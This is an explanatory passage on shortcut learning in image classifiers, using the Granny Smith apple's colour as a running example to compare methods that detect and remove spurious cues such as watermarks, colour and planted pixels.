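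Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found twelve foundation models more robust than older convolutional networks, but their accuracy still fell when the test slides differed from the training slides. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), models whose embeddings depend more on biology than on the hospital are less harmed by shortcuts. Further training can shift that balance. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the fine-tuning made every model tested more consistent across hospitals.

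### Changing colours on purpose

Laboratories change stain colours by accident, but a person could also recolour a picture to cause a mistake. People can still recognise the recoloured picture, just as they can recognise a blue strawberry. The hue shifts that Mertens and colleagues applied to ImageNet reduced networks' performance by between 11% and 42%, averaged over all shifts. This average understates the risk because an attacker could try several hues on each picture and keep the one that worked.

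How much a colour change affects a network depends on the network's training data. Penzel and Denzler trained a network called ConvMixer on pictures of dark cats and light dogs. It scored 93.9% on new pictures of the same kind, but 45.8% on pictures of light cats and dark dogs. A network trained on a natural mix of fur colours scored about 90% on both.

The network didn't use only colour. If it had, it would have got nearly every light cat and dark dog wrong, but it got 45.8% of them right, which is slightly worse than guessing. The animal's other features therefore often outweighed its fur colour. For the one dog that Penzel and Denzler examined most closely, though, darkening the fur was enough to change the prediction of both colour-biased networks, while darkening the background changed neither.

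### Cues planted in training data

A person can also alter the pictures used to train a classifier, rather than those given to it once it is finished. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, did this to protect published pictures from unwanted use in training. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and changed one pixel in each training picture, using the same colour and position for every picture in a class.

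A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures classified 15.6% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The labels were correct and the pictures looked almost unchanged, but the pixel alone separated the classes, so the network learned little else. Five other designs, including two vision transformers, scored between 11% and 22%.

One pixel covers about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture. Hermann and colleagues had found that networks favour cues that cover a larger area, but this result shows that even a tiny cue can be highly available if its colour is extreme and its position is fixed. Pretraining also offers less protection than the two-cue model of colour and shape suggests. In that model, a network that had already learned shape would keep using it. But when Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on normal CIFAR-10 pictures and trained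 it further on the altered ones, it too came to rely on the pixel.

The ISIC patches did less damage because they appear in only 46% of the benign images, so the network still had to use the lesions themselves to classify the rest. Wu and colleagues' pixel appears in every training image, so learning what a cat looks like would not improve the network's training accuracy.

### How a natural cue differs from a planted trigger

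A backdoor is a more aggressive kind of planted cue. The attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to training pictures from various classes and relabels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies pictures normally when the trigger is absent, but when it is present, the network predicts the target class whatever else the picture shows.

The ISIC classifier behaves much like this. A patch next to a cancer usually makes it predict "benign", just as the stock-photo watermark can make a classifier label a bell pepper as a Granny Smith. In each case, the classifier learned in training to link a simple cue to a label. The link hardly shows in ordinary test scores, and anyone who knows about the cue can exploit it, even if nobody planted it.

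Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, explain how natural artifacts differ from backdoor triggers. Natural artifacts arise unintentionally and appear on correctly labelled pictures, next to genuine features of the class, whereas backdoor triggers appear on pictures whose genuine features indicate a different class. They conclude that natural artifacts influence the network much less than triggers do.

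A small linear model shows why. Let shape be +1 for apples and −1 for everything else, let mark be 1 if the picture has the mark and 0 if not, and let the desired output be +1 for "apple" and −1 otherwise:

output = w₁ × shape + w₂ × mark

In both cases, fitting the unmarked pictures requires a shape weight of w₁ = 1. If the mark occurs naturally on some of the apples, fitting those pictures requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the mark's weight w₂ is 0 and the mark doesn't affect the output. If an attacker puts the mark on other things and labels them "apple", fitting those pictures requires −w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 2. The mark needs twice the weight of shape because it has to cancel the −1 from shape and still bring the total to 1.

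In this model, a natural mark gets no weight because shape always predicts the correct label. Skin lesions are much harder to classify, so a cue that is always right becomes valuable. This is probably why the ISIC patch can outweigh the appearance of a cancer even though every picture was labelled correctly. Wu and colleagues' pixel falls between the two kinds because they planted it deliberately but left the labels correct.

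The green of the Granny Smith is less like a trigger than any of these, because nobody chose it and it is a real property of the fruit. Anders and colleagues note that whether a feature counts as an artifact or a harmless clue often depends on what experts expect the model to use.

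## Finding shortcuts nobody has listed

CCE can only return concepts already in its bank, and visual counterfactuals require a person to choose a target class and study the altered pictures one by one. That is slow for a dataset the size of ImageNet, so several groups have built methods that search a whole dataset or network and give a person a short list of suspected shortcuts.

These searches are good at finding watermarks, bird feeders and water. A colour that covers the object itself is much harder to detect, for reasons that vary by search.

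### Clustering heat maps

A heat map shows how much each pixel of a picture contributed to the score of a class. One way to compute it, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score and works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share of the score, R_j, down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the values of all the pixels add up to the class score.

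A class with 1,300 pictures has 1,300 heat maps, which few people would look through. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated most of this work with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.) Given a trained classifier and the pictures of one class, SpRAy computes a heat map for each picture, shrinks the maps to a common size, and links each map to the ones most like it. Spectral clustering then divides the maps into groups with few links between them. A large jump in the eigenvalues of the resulting graph indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then inspects the groups and decides whether any look wrong.

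SpRAy clusters the maps rather than the pictures, so it groups pictures by the evidence the classifier used. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried it on the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, with an older type of classifier that is not a neural network, and it returned four groups. The evidence was the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a watermark that many of the horse photographs carry in the last two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. When the researchers pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

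Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the watermark on the horse pictures by looking at individual heat maps, so finding it again with SpRAy was mainly a check on the method. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut they had missed when they went through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network trained on the same collection needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each picture. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. SpRAy put those pictures in a group of their own. The blue padding is partly a colour cue, and it was easy to recognise as a shortcut because it lies at the border, away from the aeroplane.

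### Searching a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for 1,000. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a separability score, which compares the distance between its clusters with the spread inside them. They inspected the highest-scoring classes first and found a watermark on garbage trucks, mannequin heads in the class "stole", and two watermarks on cartons.

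To check the ranking, they inspected by hand the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring, and 63 chosen at random. High scores were a good sign of a suspicious feature, but a few of the lowest-scoring classes had one too. A high score also doesn't prove that a feature is a problem, so someone still had to judge the clusters. Among the 32 clusters for "swimming trunks", the two that stood out most showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the third showed bare male torsos.

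Anders and colleagues also tested whether the heat maps are needed. They put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and looked for unusual pictures using the network's activations instead. This simpler method detects pictures with a backdoor trigger almost perfectly, but it did hardly better than chance at detecting the patch on correctly labelled aeroplanes.

The experiment most relevant to the apple used coloured digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, Anders and colleagues made a training set in which about 20% of the examples of that digit had a distinctive colour and all other examples were white. They trained one network per set, then coloured every digit in the validation set and tested the networks on it. In the worst cases accuracy fell from about 98% to roughly 10%, because the network assigned nearly every digit to the class that had been coloured in training.

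SpRAy clearly separated coloured from white examples for six of the ten digits. For five of these, accuracy on coloured digits had dropped below 30%. The sixth was the digit 1, where the colour had reduced accuracy comparatively little. The colour also often misled the network on the digit 8, but SpRAy did not detect this.

So clustering heat maps can find a colour on the object itself, but two conditions made this easier for Anders and colleagues. They kept the values for the red, green and blue channels separate, whereas people usually add them up to draw a heat map. Also, only a fifth of the examples had the colour, so the clustering could separate them from the rest of the class.

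### Asking people about single neurons

Another approach looks for suspects inside the network. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi took a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained, because single neurons in such networks often respond to something a person can recognise. The last layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons. For each class, they ranked the neurons by their average contribution to the score:

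importance = average activation on pictures assigned to the class × weight of the neuron for the class

Crowd workers reviewed only the top five neurons. For each one, they saw the five pictures that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it even more. Five workers judged whether each neuron was core or spurious, and the majority answer became its label.

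Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, collecting 5,800 judgements on 1,160 neurons. The workers called 160 of the neurons spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they called all five neurons spurious. In a second study, workers compared pictures from the 65 that activated each spurious neuron most, setting those with the strongest responses against those with the weakest. In 95% of cases they agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing, so a label based on five pictures can apply to many more.

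Singla and Feizi also used the heat maps as masks to add noise to the highlighted regions, then measured how much accuracy an ordinary ResNet-50 lost. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than noise on at least one core region. This criterion is lenient because it allows the most damaging spurious region to be compared with the least damaging core one.

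### Ranking pictures by their spurious cues

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, people labelled 630 as spurious, in 357 classes. Moayeri and colleagues then used these neurons to sort the pictures within each class. The spuriosity of a picture is the average, over the spurious neurons of its class, of

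(activation − class average) / class standard deviation

The ranking for "otter" runs from otters in water at the top to otters on land at the bottom. The difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation pictures measures the bias for each class and requires no new photographs.

Moayeri and colleagues measured this gap for 89 models. All of them did worse without the cues, by 10 to 30 points on average. The variance of the gap was about three times as large between classes as between models, and the correlation between pairs of models' class-by-class gaps averaged 0.69. The researchers concluded that bias depends far more on what a model is trained on than on how it is trained.

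The conclusion is plausible, but these two figures support it less than they seem to. Nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so the comparison hardly varies the training data. Every model was also tested on the same 20 pictures per class. If the ten otters on land are small or blurred, every model will do badly on them and show a similar gap, whatever it has learned about water. With only ten pictures at each end, such chance differences also inflate the variation between classes, while averaging each model's results over 357 classes smooths them out.

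CLIP models, which learned from other data, did better on pictures without the cues than the general trend predicted, as one would expect if the training data matter. Adversarially trained models did worse than the trend predicted, even though they learned from the same pictures as the other ImageNet models, so the training method also matters to some extent.

In 15.7% of the 357 classes, the models did better when the cue was missing. For "car wheel", where the cue is the body of a car, the difference was 54.2 points. A car's body is also good evidence for ImageNet's several car classes. Of all the spurious features, 63.8% were a core feature of some other class.

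The method can find a colour shortcut when the colour is clearly not part of the class. Moayeri and colleagues kept the robust ImageNet network fixed, trained only a new last layer on a collection of face photographs, and found that pink was a cue for "female". People readily called this cue spurious because pink isn't part of what makes a face female. They would be unlikely to call the green of a Granny Smith spurious.

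### Splitting the evidence for a class

A drawback of looking at single neurons is that several of the top five can respond to much the same thing. For the class "groom", people labelled three such neurons spurious and one core, although the pictures they saw were nearly alike. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for combinations of neurons that vary together.

They multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight for the class, which gives a list of 2,048 contributions per picture. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these lists differ most among the training pictures of the class. The score of a class k for a picture x becomes

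score_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x) + constant

where each α is the contribution of one component, measured from the class average, and the constant contains the average itself.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation in a class, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a plain grey picture and changed it, within a limit, to raise α as far as possible. They kept the ten components whose generated pictures got the highest probability for the class. A researcher then looked at these pictures, along with the five training pictures where each component was strongest and their heat maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked the list.

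For "hummingbird", one component produced a picture of a bird feeder without a bird. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training pictures, and part of one is visible in another 15%.

A generated picture is only a hint, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that show the feature without the class object. They sorted the nine million pictures of OpenImages by the strength of the component and went through the first 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a picture if the class object was absent and three ordinary networks also assigned the picture to the class. This left 77 pictures for "hummingbird", where the feature was a feeder, and 179 for "freight car", where it was graffiti. Some of the feeder pictures contained a bee, which is an ImageNet class, but the networks still labelled them "hummingbird".

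Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that the networks misclassified, so the collection shows that a feeder can be enough for a network to predict "hummingbird", but not how often this happens. A smaller test gives a rough idea of the frequency, using ten pictures each of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags that they collected without consulting any network. The robust network classified six of the feeder pictures as hummingbirds, eight of the building pictures as gondolas and seven of the flag pictures as flagpoles.

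Many of the "hummingbird" photographs from OpenImages showed red flowers and no feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that feeders have parts that imitate flowers. The component may therefore respond to petals, to red, or to both. A heat map can't show which, because the red is on the petals.

### Removing most of the frequencies

The searches described so far all look for features at particular places in the picture. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) look for shortcuts in the frequencies that make up the whole picture. These frequencies are wave patterns of different fineness and direction that add up to the picture, and a Fourier transform calculates the strength of each one. If a network still recognises a class when only a few frequencies are left, Wang and colleagues call those few a frequency shortcut.

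An earlier method removed one frequency at a time and measured the effect, which is slow and misses frequencies that matter only in combination. The newer search tests random combinations by dividing the spectrum into large blocks, keeping a random 60% of them, and measuring how well the network recognises each class from what is left. After 500 tries, it takes the best combinations for each class, divides them into smaller blocks, and again keeps 60%. Six rounds leave 0.6⁶ of the spectrum, or about 5%.

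The newer search takes about 220 hours on one graphics card for a ResNet18 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The older method would have needed an estimated 8,500 hours, extrapolated from a ten-class subset. On that subset, the newer search found strong shortcuts in six classes, compared with two for the older method. The search runs without human input, but people then have to work out what the surviving frequencies look like.

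The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes passed when the network received only each class's best 5% of frequencies. ViT-B and CCT are transformers.

| Network | Over 10% of pictures recognised | Over 50% | Over 70% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

Strong frequency shortcuts are rare by this measure, although a random search can miss some. The measure also counts only correct recognitions, not pictures of other things mistaken for the class. The only class that ResNet18 recognised in more than 90% of the filtered pictures was "window screen", at 94%, compared with 66% of the complete pictures. Filtering leaves stripes and grids, so almost any filtered picture might look like a window screen. Applying the same filter to pictures from other classes would test this.

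Wang and colleagues mention colour as one possible reason why networks did badly on a set of black-and-white sketches. Their search can't isolate colour, because it filters images by frequency. If a network still recognised Granny Smiths from only the low, coarse frequencies, it could be using the even green of the skin or the blurred round shape, since both remain in the filtered image.

### Why the green apple gets through

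Suppose that one network recognises a patch of apple skin by its greenness, which it computes as 2G − R − B, and another by its brightness, using the greyscale formula. For a model this simple, the propagation rule gives each channel exactly its own term. Here are the results for the apple-green pixel (110, 160, 60) and for its grey copy (134, 134, 134):

| Rule | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel | Total, colour | Total, grey copy |
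|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenness | −110 | +320 | −60 | 150 | 0 |
| Brightness | +33 | +94 | +7 | 134 | 134 |

An ordinary heat map shows only the total across the colour channels. That total is about the same on the apple's skin for both rules, so a person would conclude in both cases that the network is using the apple. The separate channels do differ between the rules, which probably helped SpRAy with the coloured digits. They are harder to interpret in a deep network, because a detector for edges or texture can also weight the channels unequally. The last column needs no interpretation, because turning the pixel grey removes all the evidence for one rule and doesn't change the evidence for the other.

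Shape is not much easier to tell apart from colour. A heat map should highlight the apple's edge if the model uses its outline and the whole surface if it uses colour, but the maps in Salient ImageNet are too coarse to show the difference clearly. They come from the end of a ResNet-50, where an image of the usual size has been reduced to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. An apple might cover nine of these cells, and eight of them would contain part of its edge.

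The searches also differ in whether they would show green to a person at all. In an example with invented numbers, green skin adds 5 points to the Granny Smith score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 because nearly all the apples are green. A watermark adds 4 points, but only 4% of the pictures have one.

| Cue | Average contribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Green skin | 5.00 | 0.09 |
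| Watermark | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Singla and Feizi rank neurons by average contribution, so a neuron for green would rank near the top, and one for the watermark probably wouldn't make the top five. The workers would then label the green neuron core, because green skin is part of the apple. Moayeri and colleagues labelled five neurons for every class, including Granny Smith, but a core label would not show whether a neuron responds to the apple's colour or its shape.

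Neural PCA has the opposite problem. It finds variation, so it picks up the watermark, but most of the contribution from green is absorbed into the constant term. If a component for green did appear, the generated picture might well be greenish, since it starts from grey. But the researcher was looking for objects that don't belong to the class, which would not include green skin.

SpRAy also needs variation within a class. Pictures with the watermark could form their own cluster, as they did for garbage trucks. Granny Smith apples are nearly always green, and when all the pictures in a class depend on the same cue, they form a single cluster in which nothing stands out. The 20% of digits that were coloured were therefore much easier to detect than the green of the apples.

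The five Granny Smith neurons could still help. If one of them responds to green, sorting the 1,300 training pictures by its activation would put the red, peeled and black-and-white apples at the bottom, whatever its label. Someone could then count them in a few minutes.

### Testing for colour directly

To find out whether a network relies on the colour of an object, one has to change the colour. This means suspecting colour in advance, but not any particular colour or class, so it can still work as a search:

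1. Classify all 50,000 validation pictures in colour and in grey. For each class, count the pictures that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. A modern graphics card does this in minutes.
2. Pick the classes that lose far more than the typical class. With 50 pictures per class, a net loss of two or three could easily be chance, but a loss of 20 could not.
3. In those classes, cut out the object with segmentation software, and grey the object and the background separately.
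4. Give the object a different hue at the same brightness. If the network copes with a blue apple but not with a grey one, it needs some colour but not green in particular.
5. Paint other objects in the typical colour of the class to test whether that colour is sufficient.
6. Repeat the test on a network trained on pictures with altered colours, for comparison.

The first two steps don't require anyone to judge which features belong to an apple. If turning the pictures grey made the classifier miss enough Granny Smiths, these steps would flag that class, as well as lemon and tennis ball. The later steps take more work, mostly to check that the software has cut out the objects properly, but they are needed only for the few classes that the first two steps flag.

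## Removing a colour shortcut and what it costs

Researchers remove shortcuts by altering the training pictures, changing how much each picture counts in training, or editing the trained network. These methods suit watermarks better than the green of an apple, because a classifier can ignore a watermark without losing useful information, while green is good evidence for a Granny Smith.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these remedies on the Granny Smith class, so we have to infer their effect on it from other classes and small worked examples.

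### Greying and recolouring the training pictures

The simplest remedy is to change the colours of some training pictures at random and keep their labels. Random greyscale turns some of the pictures grey. Colour jitter shifts hue, saturation, brightness and contrast by random amounts. Stronger recolouring gives the object an entirely different hue.

The two-cue linear model, in which colour is 3 for an apple and shape is 1, shows why this works. A grey apple has colour 0 and shape 1, and its label is still +1. Zero loss now requires

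3w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ = 1

so the colour weight w₁ must be 0. An apple recoloured to −3 has the same effect.

A real network has more options than a linear model, because it can use colour when a picture has some and shape when it doesn't. Take the earlier invented numbers, where 98% of Granny Smith pictures and 10% of pictures in similar classes show green, and the shape alone gives odds of 20 to 1. Suppose also that a fifth of randomly recoloured pictures come out green. An ideal classifier would then give "Granny Smith" these probabilities:

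| Training pictures | Green apple | Grey apple | Blue apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.5% | 31% | 31% |
| Half of every class greyed | 99.5% | 95% | 31% |
| Half of every class recoloured | 98.7% | 91% | 91% |
| All recoloured | 95% | 95% | 95% |

(Where training included no grey pictures, the table assumes that the classifier treats grey as "not green".)

Greying fixes the failure in the apple test without any loss in this example. Grey becomes equally common in every class, so it is no longer evidence against an apple, while green remains as informative as before among the coloured pictures. The network learns a second way to identify the label and keeps the first, but it learns nothing about blue apples.

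Recolouring every picture stops the classifier from using colour, even when colour is informative. The error rate on ordinary green apples rises from 0.5% to 4.8%. If ImageNet had a class for red apples, recolouring would also make some labels wrong.

In practice, trained classifiers fall well short of the ideal one. Colour augmentation narrowed the gap between scores on colour and grey images in all six datasets that Singh and colleagues tested, but on birds their network still scored only about half as well on grey images as on colour ones.

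### When colour gives the answer away

Strong colour distortion is most useful in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels. SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, cuts two random crops from each photograph and trains the network to match them up. With 4,096 photographs at a time there are 8,192 crops, and the network has to find each crop's partner among the 8,191 others. For a crop i with partner j, it minimises

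−log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k≠i exp(s_ik / τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and τ is a constant. The expression in brackets is a softmax share, as in an ordinary classifier, with the partner in place of the label.

Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of the pixel values for crops from two photographs, and the histograms alone were enough to tell which photograph a crop came from. A network could therefore match two crops of a Granny Smith because both are mostly green, without learning anything about apples. Distorting the colours of each crop separately removes this shortcut.

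Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the distortion, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. They also trained ordinary labelled networks with the same distortion. These are the top-1 accuracies on ImageNet:

| Distortion strength | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

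Chen and colleagues conjecture that networks take the histogram shortcut, but they did not test what the networks trained without distortion relied on. The rise in the middle column fits this conjecture well. The networks trained with labels had less to gain from the shortcut, since a colour histogram can identify a photograph but rarely its class.

The networks trained with labels also lost 1.3 points of accuracy, or about 650 fewer correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Longer training recovered roughly half a point under strong distortion, so part of the loss comes from slower learning. The distortion also changes brightness and contrast, so not all of the rest comes from ignoring colour.

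### The cost for flowers and fruit

An average over 1,000 classes can hide larger losses where colour matters. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks with increasing colour jitter and estimated how much information the embeddings kept about each picture's colour histogram. As the jitter increased, both this information and accuracy in recognising flower species and dishes of food fell.

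Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, separated the ingredients. They pretrained networks without labels on the small pictures of CIFAR-100, then trained linear classifiers for CIFAR-100 and for 102 species of flower, with all pictures at 32 by 32 pixels:

| Colour changes in pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Colour jitter | 42.0% | 37.0% |
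| Colour jitter and random greying | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Realistic changes of lighting | 47.3% | 42.8% |

Jitter alone had almost no effect here. Adding random greying gained 18 points on mixed objects and lost 7 on flowers. Greying caused no loss in the worked example, but the two kinds of training have different requirements. SimCLR and its relatives require a grey view and a coloured view to have nearly the same embedding, which pushes colour out of the embedding. Training with labels only requires both pictures to get the same answer, so the network can still use colour to reach it. Lee and colleagues point out that labelled training still discourages the use of colour to some extent.

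The last row of the table comes from a gentler alternative, in which Zini and colleagues multiply the three colour channels by the colour of a natural light source, from a warm 3,000 kelvin to a bluish 15,000, and lower the brightness and contrast. With invented warm-light factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7, the apple-green pixel (110, 160, 60) becomes (132, 160, 42), which is still green. This preserves the information in the apple's colour, so it would do little to help a classifier recognise a grey apple.

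The harm to flowers largely disappears in bigger pictures. Zini and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks pretrained on ImageNet and pictures of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Test collection | Jitter and greying | Realistic lighting | Both networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 93.2% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Fruit and vegetables | 67.6% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| Birds | 54.5% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
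| Textures | 71.4% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

The harsher distortion now did better on flowers and on the 292 kinds of fruit and vegetable, the dataset most similar to the apple case. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are enough to identify a flower when the picture is sharp. So the popular claim that colour distortion ruins flower recognition holds for tiny pictures but is doubtful for normal-sized ones.

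Colour still helps with fruit. The last column gives results for the joined embeddings of two networks, and joining would help a little even if both networks had the same colour treatment. Joining two networks that were both trained with jitter and greying gave 70.6% on fruit and vegetables, so about four of the seven points gained come from pairing networks with different colour treatments.

Running two networks takes more compute, so Lee and colleagues instead trained a single network to also predict, from its embeddings, how two views of a picture differed in cropping and colour settings. A network can't do this if it has discarded colour. On flowers, the extra task raised the accuracy of one self-supervised ResNet-50 from 88.1% to 90.7% and that of a network pretrained with labels from 76.1% to 78.2%. Accuracy also rose on indoor scenes, where colour presumably matters less, so some of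 the benefit probably comes from predicting the cropping.

### Reweighting needs pictures that disagree

Reweighting leaves the pictures as they are and changes how much each one counts. It divides the training set into groups by label and cue, then gives every group the same total weight:

loss = average over groups of (average loss within the group)

Suppose 1,290 of the 1,300 Granny Smith images show green apples and ten do not (the real split is unknown). Each of the ten would then count 129 times as much as a green one.

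Giving the two kinds of picture equal weight works very well in the linear model with one colour-reversed picture in 100. Ordinary training first builds up a colour weight and then takes a long time to lose it. With equal weighting, the effects of the two kinds of picture on the colour weight cancel from the start, so it stays at zero, and the model learns shape in about 1/28 of the time ordinary training takes to correct its mistake.

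If we remove the reversed picture, colour and shape always agree, and the model ends at the same weights of 0.3 and 0.1 as before, however we weight the remaining pictures. A group with no pictures has no average loss, so no term in the formula penalises the colour rule. If ImageNet's Granny Smiths are all green, reweighting the class can't teach a network to recognise one of another colour.

A few exceptions might not be enough either, because a large network can memorise ten pictures. If those ten show peeled slices, it may learn to recognise peeled slices instead of whole apples without their green. Someone would have to add suitable pictures, and the easiest way to get them is to convert existing ones to greyscale.

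Balancing can have drawbacks even when every group has members. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset called UrbanCars to test this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars such as hatchbacks from country cars such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a background that matches their type (an alley for a hatchback, a forest road for a truck), and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Only 0.25% of the pictures have both a background and an object that don't match the car.

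One balancing method discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves four groups per class at 0.25% each, or 1% of the training set. The resulting model was 71.1% accurate on the usual mix of pictures, compared with 97.6% for standard training. A method that keeps all the pictures but gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss reached 91.6%. Models trained with either method relied far less on the two cues.

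### Suppressing a direction in the network

Someone who already knows what the artifact looks like can target it directly. Anders and colleagues propose two versions of what they call Class Artifact Compensation, one that retrains the network and one that doesn't.

The retraining version spreads the artifact over all the classes. For a watermark, this means cutting the mark out of an affected picture, pasting it onto a random share of the training pictures in every class, and training the network further. The mark then no longer predicts any label. Deleting the marked pictures would be simpler, but Anders and colleagues object that this also deletes whatever useful features they contain. That objection is fairly weak for the Granny Smith watermark, since only 90 of 1,300 pictures would be lost, but deleting the green pictures would remove almost the whole class.

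Their clearest success was in removing a colour shortcut. They took the networks trained with a colour on one digit, coloured 20% of the digits in all ten classes, and trained the networks further. All the networks, even those whose accuracy had fallen to about 10%, came close to their normal 99% on both coloured and uncoloured digits.

Anders and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes with artifacts pasted into the pictures, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training without them. When they put an artifact on every validation picture, the treated network did much better than the copy for the Chinese lettering found on cartons and the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles, and slightly better for the mannequin heads in the class "stole". The treatment made little difference for the watermark on garbage trucks, but that watermark hardly affected the untreated network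 either. The treatment didn't noticeably lower accuracy on normal pictures.

*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports the same remedy for detectors of fake speech that had learned to rely on a watermark. Adding a copy of the training set with the mark on every recording, genuine or fake, cut the error rate on unmarked fakes from 31.2% to 14.4%. Before that, the detectors misclassified genuine speech as fake 58% of the time when it carried the mark, but afterwards the mark changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point. The iStockphoto mark is just as easy to copy, so stamping it on random pictures of all classes would probably work for Granny Smith too.

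The version without retraining uses a concept vector v for the artifact, of the same kind as the greenness vector in CCE. An extra step inside the network replaces each internal representation x by

x − (v · x)v + (v · z)v

where z is the average for pictures without the artifact. The step removes whatever x has along v and puts in the same fixed amount for every picture. All directions at right angles to v stay as they were. This does no harm if the network represents everything else in those other directions, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. (*SwordBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the orthogonality of such edits, with stamped ImageNet pictures among its tests.)

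For the skin images in ISIC 2019, they fitted v to the coloured patches beside ordinary moles. Adding v to the internal representation of every image cut the average probability of the right class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised the probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. With the extra step, the two probabilities returned to about 0.96 and 0.52.

This recovery is weak evidence that the step removes the shortcut. The step discards everything along v, so it cancels any added amount of v exactly, whether or not v has anything to do with patches. The figures do show that v pushes predictions towards "mole" and that the step hardly disturbs pictures without the added vector. The heat maps are better evidence, because the patches lost importance and the moles gained it, but Anders and colleagues show these for only three pictures. A proper test would be to paste real patches beside melanomas, as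 Nauta and colleagues did.

A vector can also capture more than the feature it is named after. When Anders and colleagues suppressed the "shirt collar" vector in a network that had learned to associate collars with men, they also reduced the influence of uncovered ears, and overall accuracy fell.

The method without retraining would probably backfire on the apple. Suppose a green apple has a greenness of 4 inside the network and a grey one has −1. If the reference z also has a greenness of −1, the extra step gives every green apple the greenness of a grey one, and SqueezeNet already mistakes grey apples for mortars. With a reference of 4, grey apples might become recognisable again, but grey mortars would also get the greenness of a green apple. The network needs retraining to learn to use something other than greenness.

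### Cutting off spurious contributions

SpuFix, from Neuhaus and colleagues, also avoids retraining, but it limits the damage to a single class. It takes the neural PCA components that they had marked as spurious and subtracts their positive contributions α, measured from the class average, from the class score:

new score = score − sum over spurious components of max(α, 0)

If a bird feeder adds 3 points to "hummingbird", the 3 points go. If its absence subtracts 1 point, that stays.

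To use the fix on another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network that varies most closely with α over the training pictures of the class. No new labels are necessary. They measured the effect on their benchmark of spurious features without the class object, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Network | Spurious score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
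| ResNet-101 | 0.748 → 0.795 | 82.8% → 82.8% |
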